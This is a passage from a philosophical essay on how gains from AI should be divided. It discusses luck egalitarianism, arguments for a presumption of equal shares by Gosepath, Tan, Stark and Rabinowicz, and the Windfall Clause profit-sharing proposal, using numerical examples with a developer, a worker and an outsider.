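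| Part of the 90 that the developer is responsible for | Developer's gain | Worker's gain | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The rule therefore allows anything from equal shares to the developer keeping the whole gain, depending on c, so people who accept it could disagree about shares almost as much as Nozick and an egalitarian do. They would also have to decide whether the rule applies to the original 15 units. If c is 30 and each person is responsible for what they already had, the three finish with 60, 24 and 21 units. If c is 30 but the original holdings were also luck, they finish with 55, 25 and 25.

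Once people agree on c, the rule provides a baseline income for people whose choices earn them nothing, which Lang found missing from luck egalitarianism. With c at 30, the baseline is a gain of 20. It can't exceed an equal share of what luck produced, so it doesn't have to rise to the level of the highest earner, as Smilansky feared it would.

Stark objects that the rule doesn't produce equality. With c at 30, the developer gains 50 and the others gain 20 each, and a luck egalitarian would regard that as fully just. She argues that the rule is no use as a default because it already includes the inequalities that people's choices are supposed to justify, so nobody has a reason to depart from it. This is a good objection to using the rule to support a presumption that the whole 90 should be shared equally. It matters less to someone who only wants to know how to divide the unearned part, since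 the rule does require equal shares of that part.

### Like cases

The claim that talent is arbitrary doesn't by itself entail that the unearned part should be divided equally. Suppose c is 30, which leaves 60 units that nobody is responsible for. If the developer takes 30 of them and the other two people take 15 each, the developer benefits from something they aren't responsible for, but so does everyone if they take 20 each. Cohen's complaint about benefits that are out of line with responsibility must therefore be that the developer gets more of the 60 than others who are no less responsible for it. If the complaint were about each person's share taken singly, it would count against equal shares too. Understood as a comparison, the complaint is an application of Freeman's principle of treating like cases alike, which the arbitrariness of talent doesn't entail. Arbitrariness rules out one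 difference between the three people as a reason for treating them differently, and the principle then requires equal treatment if no relevant differences remain.

Even when no one is responsible for the gains, there may well be reasons to favour someone. The outsider started with 1 unit and the developer with 10, and a prioritarian would count that as a reason to give the outsider more of the 60. An illness that costs 20 to treat might also be a reason to give someone more. A follower of Nozick would say that the 60 already belongs to somebody, because people produced it. So the claim that there is no reason to favour anyone is true only if all such reasons must come from responsibility. Luck egalitarians may believe that, but someone can agree that talent is arbitrary without believing it.

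Treating like cases alike doesn't always require equal amounts either. If the three drew lots for the 60 and the winner took everything, they would have had equal chances. The group of like cases could also be very large. Seven more outsiders would be no more and no less responsible for the 60 than the first three, and including them would cut each share from 20 to 6.

Albertsen and Midtgaard mention two ways to defend equality among people who have not yet made any choices. Shelly Kagan suggests that these people are equally deserving, so they should have the same. Serena Olsaretti prefers to say that desert doesn't yet apply to anyone, and that where desert can't justify inequality because it doesn't apply, "we should go for equality". Her view describes a windfall better, since it is hard to believe that each of the three deserves exactly 20 units that none of them helped bring about.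 But if desert doesn't apply, it supports equal shares no more than unequal ones, so she needs a separate reason to go for equality.

### How much is the developer responsible for?

People disagree about c partly because they hold different theories of responsibility. Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, describes two unemployed people. Sandy can't find work because of a disability, while Tony lost his jobs by repeatedly turning up late. Dworkin's theory follows everyday judgment and treats only Tony as responsible. Knight asks us to suppose that free will doesn't exist. Then neither is responsible, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for a state that knew this to help only Sandy. If free will doesn't exist, c is also 0, and the developer's years of work don't affect how the gains are divided.

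Another part comes from gambles. Suppose the 30 was the prize in a risky project with a one in three chance of success. Dworkin would generally let the developer keep it as good option luck. Knight thinks it is arbitrary for some people to gain and others to lose from identical gambles. If the developer is responsible only for having taken the risk, c might be the project's average return of 10. That reduces the developer's gain from 50 to 36.7. Rivals who took the same risk and failed may then have as good a claim to 10 as the developer.

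Effort is even harder to separate from talent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's four-person example, high effort brought an extra 10 units, and Adam's and Beatrice's efforts depended on their talents, while Claude's and Dorothy's did not. The table applies Cohen's rule to the four people under three views of what they are responsible for.

| | Adam | Beatrice | Claude | Dorothy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
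| Talent | Low | High | Low | High |
| Effort | Low | High | High | Low |
| Actual reward | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Responsible for actual effort | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Responsible for average effort, with and without talent | 20 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Responsible for nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If actual effort counts, Beatrice and Claude each keep their extra 10, and all four share the other 60. If average effort counts, Beatrice keeps only 5 and Adam gains 5 for work he never did. The developer may well be like Beatrice. Many people who spend years on mathematics would have given up early if they had been bad at it, and nobody can easily tell which ones.

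Separating the effects of talent from those of choice is difficult even when talent doesn't affect how hard people work, because it can still affect how much their work produces. Vallentyne gives the example of smoking, which may do great harm to someone with a particular cancer gene and little harm to someone without it. There is no simple way to say how much of the harm comes from the choice to smoke and how much from the gene.

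The four-person example avoids this problem because effort adds 10 for everyone, talented or not. Suppose instead that it adds 20 for the talented, so that Beatrice earns 40 and the total is 90. If she is responsible for the whole 20, she gets 35 under Cohen's rule and Claude gets 25. If she is responsible only for the 10 that the same effort would have earned without talent, she and Claude get 27.5 each. The gap between these two results could be enormous in AI, since an hour of work by someone with rare skills and a large data centre may produce thousands of times more than an hour of equally hard work by someone else.

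Vallentyne proposes measuring people against their own opportunities. Two people who each produce 70% of the best they could would earn the same credit, even if one produces far more. This seems fairer than comparing raw output. But it gives a percentage rather than a number of units, so someone would still have to decide how many of the 90 units that 70% is worth.

The developer's choices also affect other people. Miller, in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, thinks the theory makes sense when people's choices affect only what they have. In his example, two people start with identical bowls of unripe peaches. One waits until the fruit is ripe and the other eats it too early, so they end up unequal, but neither has affected the other's peaches. An AI system that costs the worker 3 in wages is different, because the result of the developer's choice is brute luck for the worker. If the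 developer is held responsible for that loss, c might be 27 instead of 30, and the gains would be 48, 21 and 21. Cohen came to worry that people's use of fair shares was "bound to lead to a distribution flecked by luck".

What people are responsible for can also depend on the rules for sharing. Vallentyne returns to Deserving and Undeserving and supposes both knew in advance that a tax would take any fish found on the beach and use it to reward those who went fishing. Deserving's 10 units are then a foreseeable result of her choice rather than luck, so letting her keep them all is consistent with sharing luck equally.

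Similarly, a developer who builds a system under a law that lets developers keep the first 40 units can say that the 40 was the known result of building it. If the law let them keep only 20, they could say the same of the 20. Cohen's rule would give the outsider 16.7 in the first case and 23.3 in the second, but a legislature can't use it to decide which law to pass.

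## Equality as a default from equal worth or from ignorance

An egalitarian can defend equal shares without appealing to talent or luck. Equal shares might be the default because people have equal moral worth, so anyone who gets less than others can demand a reason. Or they might be the default because whoever divides the gains doesn't know enough to favour anyone. If either argument works, it applies to the gain of 90 even if the developer fully deserves their talent.

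### Does equality need a reason?

The best-known statement of the presumption comes from a 1956 essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which he later summarised in *Aristotelian Society Synopses II* (Berlin 1961). Berlin argues that if he divides a cake equally among ten people, nobody expects him to defend the division, but any other division calls for a special reason. *Liberalism and Equality* (Watkins 1956) quotes the essay's claim that "equality needs no reasons, only inequality does so".

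Berlin thought that this attitude relies on two further ideas, that rules are good in themselves and that equality is too. He concluded that equality is one ultimate end among many. People can't justify it by appealing to anything else, because it is one of the ends they use to justify their actions. But happiness and liberty are also ends, and nothing in his account makes equality the default.

Berlin was also less impressed by the argument about reasons than its later users have been. In *Equality, Liberty and Variety*, a radio discussion (Berlin and Vaizey 1974), he said it didn't seem "very cogent" to him. A rule that sent every red-haired man to prison would treat everyone under it alike, so applying a rule consistently doesn't amount to equal treatment in any sense an egalitarian cares about. O'Brian (2010), in *Equality in Law and Philosophy*, adds that even an attractive rule for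 everybody need not be egalitarian. The principle O'Brian favours lets each person live as they see fit, provided they respect the same freedom in others. It applies to the developer, the worker and the outsider alike, but doesn't specify how their holdings should compare.

Within months of the 1956 essay, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins replied that a principle of treating people equally unless a relevant difference justifies doing otherwise also requires treating them unequally when there is such a difference. Since people's circumstances differ greatly, he thought the principle creates a presumption against uniform treatment. During the war, equal rations for vegetarians, coalminers and invalids soon struck people as unfair. In the AI example, one of the three people built the system and another has almost nothing, and the principle gives no guidance until someone decides which of their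 differences matter.

### Gosepath's demand for justification

In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, the philosopher Stefan Gosepath agrees that writers who rely on the presumption rarely argue for it, and he tries to do so. In his version, everyone should have strictly equal shares unless a relevant difference justifies unequal ones for reasons everyone could accept.

Gosepath applies the presumption of equality only to what is left after people have met all justified claims of need, merit, acquired rights and so on. Suppose all three people accept that the developer should have 30 of the 90 for building the system and that the outsider should have 20 to treat an illness. The presumption then divides the remaining 40 equally, so the developer gains about 43 in total, the outsider 33 and the third person 13. If justified claims used up the whole 90, the presumption would never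 apply. He accepts that the presumption is therefore compatible with a highly stratified society.

He derives the presumption from two premises. The first is that justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, which rules out arbitrary treatment. The second is that a norm is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it. Any distribution that people can change must therefore have a justification that each of them could accept. Anyone who has less under an unequal distribution can ask why, and if there is no good answer, only an equal distribution is legitimate. He doesn't think the presumption follows from treating like cases alike, which was Freeman's ground for sharing unearned gains equally. That principle applies only once we know that the cases are alike, and a default has to work before we know.

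Gosepath considers three alternatives to equality as the default when people have no reason for either equality or inequality. They could regard every distribution as equally acceptable, draw lots, or leave things as they are until somebody gives a reason to change them. He rejects all three because some people would have less than others and nobody could tell them why. By this reasoning, an owner who says "I may have no claim to this, but neither has anyone else" is defending a distribution that is unjust simply because it lacks a justification.

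However, the developer can also ask for a reason if an equal division leaves them with 35 when the market would have given them 103, a loss of 68. Gosepath can answer that the developer has no less than anyone else, but this assumes that people's complaints depend on how their shares compare with those of others. If complaints depend instead on what each person would otherwise have had, the developer has a complaint and the outsider, whom the market would have left with 1, does not. The argument reaches equality because equal division is already its baseline for judging who has a complaint. Gosepath says that the presumption depends on a substantive moral view, and he adds in a footnote that he assumes people are by and large equal in the relevant sense.

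Gosepath's case against lotteries is also weaker than it looks. A lottery can be justified to the loser on the ground that they had the same chance as the winner. Gosepath accepts this justification when people have agreed to draw lots, and he thinks lots may be the best method for indivisible goods. For divisible goods, he insists that a difference in shares must reflect some difference between the people, which is a further commitment to equal outcomes over equal chances.

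### Tan's argument from equal worth

The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan (2011), in *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, defends luck egalitarianism. In a book published the following year, he connected it to the equal worth of persons. Stark reconstructs the reasoning in six steps, after correcting a slip that would have condemned equality itself for being partly a matter of luck:

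1. Persons have equal moral worth as agents.
2. So distributive equality is the moral default.
3. Departures from equality are justified when they express people's agency.
4. So departures that people's choices produce are justified.
5. Departures that reflect luck and not choice fail to treat people as moral equals.
6. So those departures are unjustified.

The important step is from 1 to 2, and Stark denies that 2 follows. Equal worth is compatible with a winner-takes-all lottery, as long as everyone has the same odds. It is also compatible with giving people what they deserve, because the same standard of desert can apply to everyone, and with self-ownership, which gives each person the same right to their own body and labour, even if one of them earns 103 by using it. A supporter of any of these views could sincerely accept the first premise and reject the second.

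Tan never claimed to have proved the second premise. In a passage that Stark quotes, he calls the ideal of equal moral agency, together with its egalitarian consequences, a "starting intuition" common to most luck egalitarians. A review of his book *Justice, Institutions and Luck* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise describes his equal baseline as resting on basic intuitions about moral equality. That may be a reasonable starting point for a luck egalitarian, but it gives a follower of Nozick no reason to accept the premise.

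Stark has another objection that applies even if equal worth does support equal shares. On Tan's account, an inequality that comes from choice also treats people as moral equals. Suppose the three people could each have 35, or could have 45, 30 and 30 because the developer chose to work longer. If both divisions respect everyone's worth, it is unclear why the equal one should be only provisionally just while the unequal one is just without qualification. Tan might answer that the unequal division also respects people's agency, but he can't easily count that as a separate merit, because he objects to inequalities from luck on the ground that they ignore agency and so fail to treat people as equals.

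### Equal standing without equal shares

Other egalitarians accept equal worth but deny that it concerns shares. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, not to make up for bad luck. On her view, people can claim whatever they need to function as equal citizens, which may well be less than an equal share. Samuel Scheffler takes a similar position and, in a passage that Gosepath quotes, describes the ideal society as "a cooperative arrangement among equals" who have the same social standing.

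On this relational view, the gap between the developer and the outsider matters because of what it lets the developer do to the outsider. If they have 45 and 30, the outsider can probably turn down a bad job and take part in politics on much the same terms as the developer. If they have 103 and 1, the outsider may have to accept whatever the developer offers. Even if everyone gained 30, the other two could still depend on the developer's goodwill if the developer alone decided who could use the AI system.

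So the relational view rules out some divisions but doesn't select one of the rest. Gosepath thinks it also needs a fuller theory of justice to identify domination and exploitation, which are seldom self-evident, and to specify which rights and goods equal standing requires. Anderson and Scheffler could accept this. They mainly disagree with Tan about whether equal worth creates a presumption about shares at all, and the range of divisions compatible with equal worth suggests they are right that it does not.

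### Stark's three requirements

From the failures she finds in these and similar arguments, Stark draws three requirements for any ground that is supposed to make equality the default and still allow just departures from it:

1. The ground must actually produce equality, and not a division that already contains some inequalities.
2. The ground must entail equality, because otherwise another division could be the default.
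3. The unequal division to which people depart must also satisfy the ground, because otherwise that division would be unjust.

Cohen's rule for unearned gains fails requirement 1, since it lets people keep different amounts from the start. More fundamentally, requirements 2 and 3 conflict. If equal worth entails that each of the three people should have 35, then a division of 45, 30 and 30 violates equal worth, however much the developer worked for the extra 10, and no departure from equal shares can be just. If equal worth permits 45, 30 and 30, then it doesn't entail 35 each, and a defender of that division could just as well propose it as the default.

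A theory can escape the conflict by making the right division depend on circumstances, as Stark thinks Rawls's theory does. Luck egalitarians can't easily do the same, because they would have to say that equality is just provided that people's choices produce no inequality, and choices almost always will.

Requirement 3 may be too strict. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may rightly break that promise in order to take an injured stranger to hospital. The promise still counts against going, but the stranger's injury outweighs it. An egalitarian could likewise say that equal worth always counts in favour of equal shares, but that a large enough benefit to everyone outweighs it. Departing from equal shares would then be just overall, even though it conflicted with equal worth, the ground of the default.

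Stark considers a view of this sort, on which equality is one value among several, and replies that it gives equality no special position. If utility, mutual benefit and equality all count, she argues, we should weigh them together, and we have no more reason to start from equality and look for reasons to depart from it than to start from the largest total. The example of the promise supports her. Meeting the friend was the default because the person had promised to do it. Equal shares would need a similar basis to be the default, and equal worth doesn't provide one because it is compatible with too many other divisions.

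### The burden of proof

Defenders of equality might stop trying to justify it and say only that people who favour unequal shares must argue first. Gosepath compares this to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Stark tests that comparison and another from the philosophy of religion. Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun. It would be absurd to make doubters disprove the claim, because it is designed to be impossible to disprove. But people who favour unequal shares haven't protected their view from criticism in this way, so the example gives no reason to place the burden of proof on them.

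Courts have better reasons for presuming innocence, including some about wrongful convictions and the power of the state. Stark adds another from the legal theorist Hamish Stewart, who holds that people have a right to the presumption of innocence simply because they are persons, who are without reproach until they do something wrong. Stark notes that this closely resembles the arguments from equal worth, so a similar defence of the presumption of equality would face the difficulties already described.

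Stark's main objection remains that egalitarians usually presume equality as a belief about justice, not as a rule for acting in ignorance. This is a fair description of Tan, but not of everyone. In *On the presumption of equality*, Juha Räikkä (2019) understands the presumption as a rule for people who don't know whether cases are similar or different. Räikkä also complains that commentators have confused this rule with the claim that all people are relevantly similar and so deserve similar treatment unless there is a specific reason against it. The rule closely resembles the presumption of innocence, and Stark's objection doesn't refute it.

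Another weakness of the comparison with a trial is that the developer can use it too. An acquittal leaves the accused with the freedom they already had. If a government wants to take half the developer's stock, the closest parallel to the presumption of innocence would be a rule that the government must prove its case first, which would make existing holdings the default. Gosepath would reply that existing holdings also need a justification, but he would then be relying on his two premises rather than on the comparison.

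### Dividing in ignorance

In the most precise argument for an equal default, equality is purely a rule for acting under ignorance. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011), in *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness*, thinks of unfairness as the distance between how people are treated and how they deserve to be treated. An allocator who can't tell the claimants apart has no reason to expect the fair division to favor one over another. Equal treatment normally lies in the middle of the possible divisions, so it should minimize expected unfairness.

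To state this exactly, let d(a, b) be the unfairness of division a if b is the fair division, and let P(b) be the probability that b is fair. Then

expected unfairness of a = the sum, over every possible b, of P(b) × d(a, b).

The allocator's information does not distinguish between the claimants if swapping their shares never changes the probability that a division is fair. For example, a division of 8 and 2 must be exactly as likely to be fair as one of 2 and 8. Rabinowicz also assumes, for simplicity, that exactly one division is fair and exactly one is equal.

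Whether equal division minimizes expected unfairness depends on d, the measure of distance between divisions. Rabinowicz considers sets that each consist of a division and all the divisions that result from reshuffling its shares among the claimants. He requires that, for every such set, the equal division's average distance to the members be no greater than any other division's. He proves that this condition is sufficient for equal division to minimize expected unfairness, because an allocator who can't tell the claimants apart must regard all the members of a set as equally likely to be the fair division. He also proves that it is necessary, because if another division had a smaller average distance to the members of some set, an allocator who was sure that the fair division belonged to that set should choose that other division.

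Suppose two people have a claim to 10 units, and the fair shares are equally likely to be 8 and 2 or 2 and 8. An equal split is off by 3 for each person in either case. A split of 8 and 2 is either exactly right or off by 6 for each person. The table compares the two splits under four measures of unfairness.

| How errors count | Equal split, expected | Equal split, worst case | 8 and 2, expected | 8 and 2, worst case |
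|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 18 | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| Square root of that sum | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Any error at all counts as 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If we sum squared errors, the equal split has half the expected unfairness of the other, because squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. If we sum absolute errors, the two tie in expectation, though the equal split still has the better worst case. Rabinowicz shows that equality is never worse in expectation or in the worst case for a family of measures that includes those in the second and third rows. Ties are possible, and they are common with only two claimants. With three, the choice of measure can matter more. If one person deserves 60 of the 90 units and the others deserve 15 each, but nobody knows who deserves the 60, the square-root measure gives equal shares an expected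 unfairness of about 36.7, against 42.4 for picking someone at random to get the 60. The sum of absolute errors still gives a tie.

The last row counts against equality. If a division is either just or unjust, with no degrees of injustice, the equal split is certain to be unjust, while the unequal split has an even chance of being just. Anyone who accepts this standard should gamble on the unequal split. But few people judge shares this way, since giving 2 to someone whose just share is 8 seems worse than giving them 7.9.

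In all four rows, the allocator knows that the two people don't deserve equal shares. Rabinowicz stresses that his argument doesn't require equal deserts to be likely or even possible. He also doesn't need to assume that treating equals unequally is worse than treating unequals equally. *On the presumption of equality* relies more on such comparisons, arguing that an allocator can sometimes easily justify an equal distribution by comparing how bad the possible errors would be.

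Equal treatment can also be the wrong choice when the goods can't be divided equally. Rabinowicz imagines a committee that has two scholarships, one better than the other, and can't tell which of two deserving candidates has the stronger case. It can treat them equally only by giving neither a scholarship, which is worse than giving the better one to the wrong candidate. The obvious solution is to toss a coin, but he denies that this is equal treatment, because one candidate still gets the better scholarship.

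Something similar could happen with AI if equal shares reduced the total. Suppose the fair shares are 40, 25 and 25, but the allocator doesn't know which of the three people should get the 40, and an equal division would shrink the total from 90 to 60. Giving each person 20 misses the fair shares by 30 in total. Giving the 40 to someone at random and 25 to each of the others is right one time in three and misses by 30 otherwise, for an average of 20. On this measure, equal shares are worse on average and no better in the worst case.

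### How weak a reason can defeat the presumption?

An allocator is rarely this ignorant. Suppose the allocator has some evidence that the first person is the one who deserves 8 of the 10 units. Depending on how error is measured, slight evidence may be enough to justify abandoning the equal split, or even strong evidence may not be. The table shows how much the first person should get if the allocator wants to minimize expected squared error, expected absolute error, or the worst possible error.

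| Chance that the first person deserves 8 | Squared error | Absolute error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Anything from 2 to 8 | 5 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 8 | 5 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With absolute errors, the equal split is no longer the best division once the evidence favours one person even slightly. With squared errors, the best shares move away from equality gradually as the evidence gets stronger. Only someone who considers just the worst case would still choose 5 each when the chance is 90%.

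Gosepath comes close to this last position when he requires anyone who wants more than an equal share to give a justification that everyone could accept, and compares this requirement to proving guilt in court. Courts set a high standard because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal. In the example, though, neither error is worse than the other. Giving each person 5 units deprives the first of 3 that are very probably theirs, and the small chance that those 3 belong to the second doesn't seem enough to justify that. An allocator can have good enough reason to divide unequally without being able to prove that the claimants differ.

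### Are the people dividing AI gains ignorant?

In *On the presumption of equality*, Räikkä says the presumption applies only when the allocator does not know the right criterion for dividing the goods, the relevant facts about the people, or both, and cannot postpone the decision. Räikkä adds that its use has important limits even then.

Governments and companies that want to share the gains from AI can find out who owns the stock, who worked on the systems, what people earn and, roughly, who has lost a job. They can often postpone a decision, since a fund can hold shares for years before paying anything out. But waiting would not always help, because the facts they are missing, such as how much of a system's value comes from inherited knowledge, may be impossible to discover.

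Legislators are more plausibly ignorant about which criterion should decide the division. But uncertainty between criteria leads to equal shares only if the divisions they recommend average out to equal shares. Suppose a legislator is evenly torn between Gauthier's theory, which in one version of the example gives the three people gains of 75, 15 and 0, and equal final holdings, which require gains of 25, 31 and 34. The division with the least expected squared error is the average of the two, 50, 23 and 17. To arrive at 30 each by Rabinowicz's route, the legislator would have to think the outsider as likely as the developer to deserve 75, and hardly anyone who knows what the two did would think that.

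Most people who argue about how to divide the gains aren't uncertain. A follower of Nozick and a luck egalitarian may each be quite confident and still disagree. They might settle on equal shares as a compromise, but neither would be treating equality as a default.

An egalitarian could ask the legislator to ignore the differences between the three people, much as Rawls's veil of ignorance hides them. But the legislator knows about these differences and would need a reason to disregard them. The obvious reason is that they are morally arbitrary, but an egalitarian who gives that reason is relying on the same argument that the appeals to equal worth and ignorance were meant to replace.

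Ignorance seems a good reason for equal shares within large groups. Few governments could say which of millions of outsiders wrote the text that a system learned from, or how much each contribution was worth. Rabinowicz suggests extending his result to cases where the allocator can tell some people apart but not others. For goods like cake, he conjectures that the allocator should add up what the indistinguishable people would receive and divide the total equally among them. If eight outsiders are to have 24 units between them and no record distinguishes their claims, that is a reason to give them 3 each, but it doesn't explain why the group should have 24 units rather than 8 or 80.

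## The Windfall Clause: a pledge to give without a rule for dividing

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), one of the first detailed proposals for sharing the profits of AI, specifies how much a company should give away but leaves open who should get it. O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if they ever earn a windfall, defined roughly as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Companies would sign well before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much.

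### How much a company would give

The clause works like an income tax with brackets. The authors offer these rates as an illustration and expect others to improve on them.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profit in that bracket to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

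In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. They tie the brackets to world output because rapid growth could make what looks like a windfall today seem modest later. The top rate applies only to profits above the last threshold, so a company would always give away less than half of its profits.

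### The stated grounds

In the proposal, "common good" refers to a principle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that a company could honour it by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. So equal shares were only one option from the start. The principle requires that everyone benefit. Everyone would still benefit if one person gained 88 units and two others gained 1 each.

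O'Keefe and colleagues add more specific reasons. AI might one day do nearly all work better than people can, leaving many people unable to earn a living however hard they retrained. Donated profits could serve as "unemployability insurance". Profits might also go mostly to the shareholders of a few firms. They observe that many philosophers and much of the public regard extreme inequality as bad in itself. They cite an encyclopedia article by Gosepath for this but don't use his presumption of equality. They also argue that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that vast fortunes bring political power.

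Another reason is social stability, since people whose living standards hold up during the transition are less likely to demand drastic measures. People can also agree on terms more easily while conditions are calm than after some have become much richer and others resentful.

Since the clause is voluntary, *The Windfall Clause* argues that signing it would benefit a company by earning goodwill, helping with hiring and making governments less inclined to seize its assets. The paper cites one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. It also cites a precedent from 1946, when the mining company Union Minière, worried about criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The company had made a fortune selling Congolese uranium for the atomic bomb, and the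 governor declined the offer because accepting it would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

The promise is also cheap while a windfall remains unlikely. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, the expected cost, discounted at 10% a year, was about $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million, adjusted for inflation. With a 50% chance, the expected cost would be over $32 billion, which is why *The Windfall Clause* calls the project time-sensitive. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack later extended a model of the race to build transformative AI and found that firms often have reason to join such a clause.

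This use of uncertainty resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, since companies would sign before they knew which of them would win. But their ignorance only makes them more willing to pay. It doesn't help determine who should receive the money, and the recipients aren't party to the agreement.

### Four requirements and three sketches

O'Keefe and colleagues say plainly that they "will not offer a full blueprint for distribution". They list four desirable features of whatever body hands out the money:

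- Effectiveness: the money should do as much good as possible per dollar, or else be aimed at the particular harms of AI.
- Accountability: safeguards such as outside review should stop the people in charge from favouring themselves or their friends.
- Legitimacy: since the clause is meant to benefit everyone, everyone should have some say.
- Company support: firms must be willing to sign, so the body should consider their interests.

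*The Windfall Clause* warns that these features may conflict, and only effectiveness bears directly on shares. Even on effectiveness, it allows for competing ideas of what is good. It asks whether all states should get equal shares, whether allocation should be per head, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner, but it doesn't answer these questions. It does call worldwide distribution "a sensible default assumption", but this default concerns who should receive a share and leaves the size of each share undecided.

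An appendix describes three bodies that could distribute the money. The first is a fund whose experts would give grants to whatever improves global welfare most cheaply. The second, the AI for Good Fund, would pay teams to use AI to advance the United Nations' development goals. The third is a Windfall Trust, with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary.

The Windfall Trust comes closest to an equal default, but *The Windfall Clause* doesn't argue that anyone is owed an equal share. The advantages it lists are practical. Everybody would have a reason to wish the company well, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account through ordinary trust law. The paper also says that the money might go to any of the three bodies, to all of them or to something else.

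Elsewhere they argue against relying on equal cash payments alone. Divided among 10 billion people, $488 billion would come to about $49 each. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found malaria prevention and deworming more cost-effective than cash grants. Equal payments also do little to fund public goods and are poorly targeted at people AI has harmed. They conclude that a universal basic income, if included, should be only part of the plan.

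The three-person example shows how much the Windfall Clause leaves undecided. If the developer, the worker and the outsider are the whole world and their 105 units are its annual output, the market leaves the developer with 103, of which 93 is profit, and the other two with 1 each. Under the illustrative brackets, the developer owes about 43 and keeps about 60.

| Who gets the 43 | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
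|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 74.2 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| The poorest, who gain most from each unit | 59.9 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| The worker, who lost wages to automation | 59.9 | 44.1 | 1 |

The proposal contains a reason for each row. An equal trust gives everyone cause for goodwill, extra money matters most to the poorest, and unemployability insurance would go to people who have lost their work. A company could honour the clause in full under any of the three. The last row gives the outsider none of the 43, which goes against the aim of benefiting everyone, but giving the outsider even 1 unit would meet that objection.

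### Is luck part of the argument?

The clause defines a windfall by the size of a company's profits, not by how the company came by them, although the word suggests luck. Two companies with the same profits would owe the same amount, even if one succeeded through decades of work and the other stumbled on the right idea. A merely lucky company with profits of 0.05% of world output would owe nothing.

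O'Keefe and colleagues also don't argue that the people who build AI don't deserve their talents. They come nearest in two remarks. The first is that AI could leave people unemployed through no fault of their own, and that voters of all parties are more willing to help such people. This concerns the bad luck of those who lose their jobs, and a person could accept it while believing that the developer fully deserves all of the gains. The second, in a discussion of capping investors' returns, mentions windfalls that go mainly to "a small number of fortunate shareholders", but they don't base any argument on it.

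The Windfall Clause suggests that the public has a claim because everyone will have borne the risks of developing AI. It also suggests that, since governments have paid for basic research and for training engineers, it seems appropriate for the public to recover some of its investment. These claims to compensation and repayment don't depend on anyone's talent being undeserved, and dividing the gains according to them might lead to very unequal shares. Citizens of a country that had funded decades of research could ask for more than citizens of one that hadn't.

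A more recent paper, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), does appeal to luck. It argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to them. Its five arguments appeal to human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the knowledge that humanity has built up together, and injustice in the world economy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone must gain something substantial. It doesn't follow that everyone must gain the same amount, and the five arguments may support different amounts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the argument from human rights seems to stop applying once people's underlying needs are met. On that argument, an outsider who needed 10 units to live on could claim 9 more, but there would be no rule for dividing the rest of the gain.

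### Lower prices instead of donations

The clause assumes that a company first makes an enormous profit and then gives some of it away. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, ask how a laboratory could best use a transformative technology to benefit humanity. They find that charging lower prices can create more welfare than extracting large profits.

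For example, suppose it costs the developer 2 units to serve each customer, and the service is worth 30 to the worker and 10 to the outsider. If the developer must charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging 30. Only the worker buys, the developer makes 28, and the worker is no better off. Even if the developer donates all its profit, the three people together gain only 28. At a price of 2, both customers buy. The worker gains 28 and the outsider gains 8, for a total of 36. Donating profits could not recover the extra 8, because it comes from serving the outsider, who doesn't buy at the higher price.

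Low prices divide the gain according to how much use people can make of the service. Here the worker gains three and a half times as much as the outsider, who may well be poorer. Schnidman and Korinek also find that a laboratory can charge different prices so that more of the benefit reaches people especially in need, for example in poor countries. If the worker pays 12 and the outsider pays nothing, the worker gains 18, the outsider 10 and the developer 8. The aim of maximising welfare does not single out equal gains of 12 each, which would require the worker to pay 18 and the developer to pay the outsider 2 for using the service.

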